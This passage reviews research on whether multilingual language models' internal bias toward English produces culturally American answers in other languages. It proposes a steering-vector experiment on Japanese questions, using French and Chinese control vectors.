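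No published experiment seems to link a model's internal lean toward English to biased output. The closest is by Zhong and colleagues, who asked Llama-2 about "our country" in Japanese and found American answers in its middle layers, but they didn't test whether closeness to English words produced those answers. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* altered hidden states to change the culture of the output, but it used features for cultures and didn't measure latent language.

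Lim and colleagues warn that pushing models toward English might reinforce cultural biases, but they measured only accuracy, consistency and transfer. Researchers could test for this bias by adding the same steering vectors while a model answers open questions in Japanese about food, holidays or family life, and counting how many answers become more American. They would also need vectors of equal length toward French and Chinese, because any strong push could make the model answer as if the question were not about Japan.
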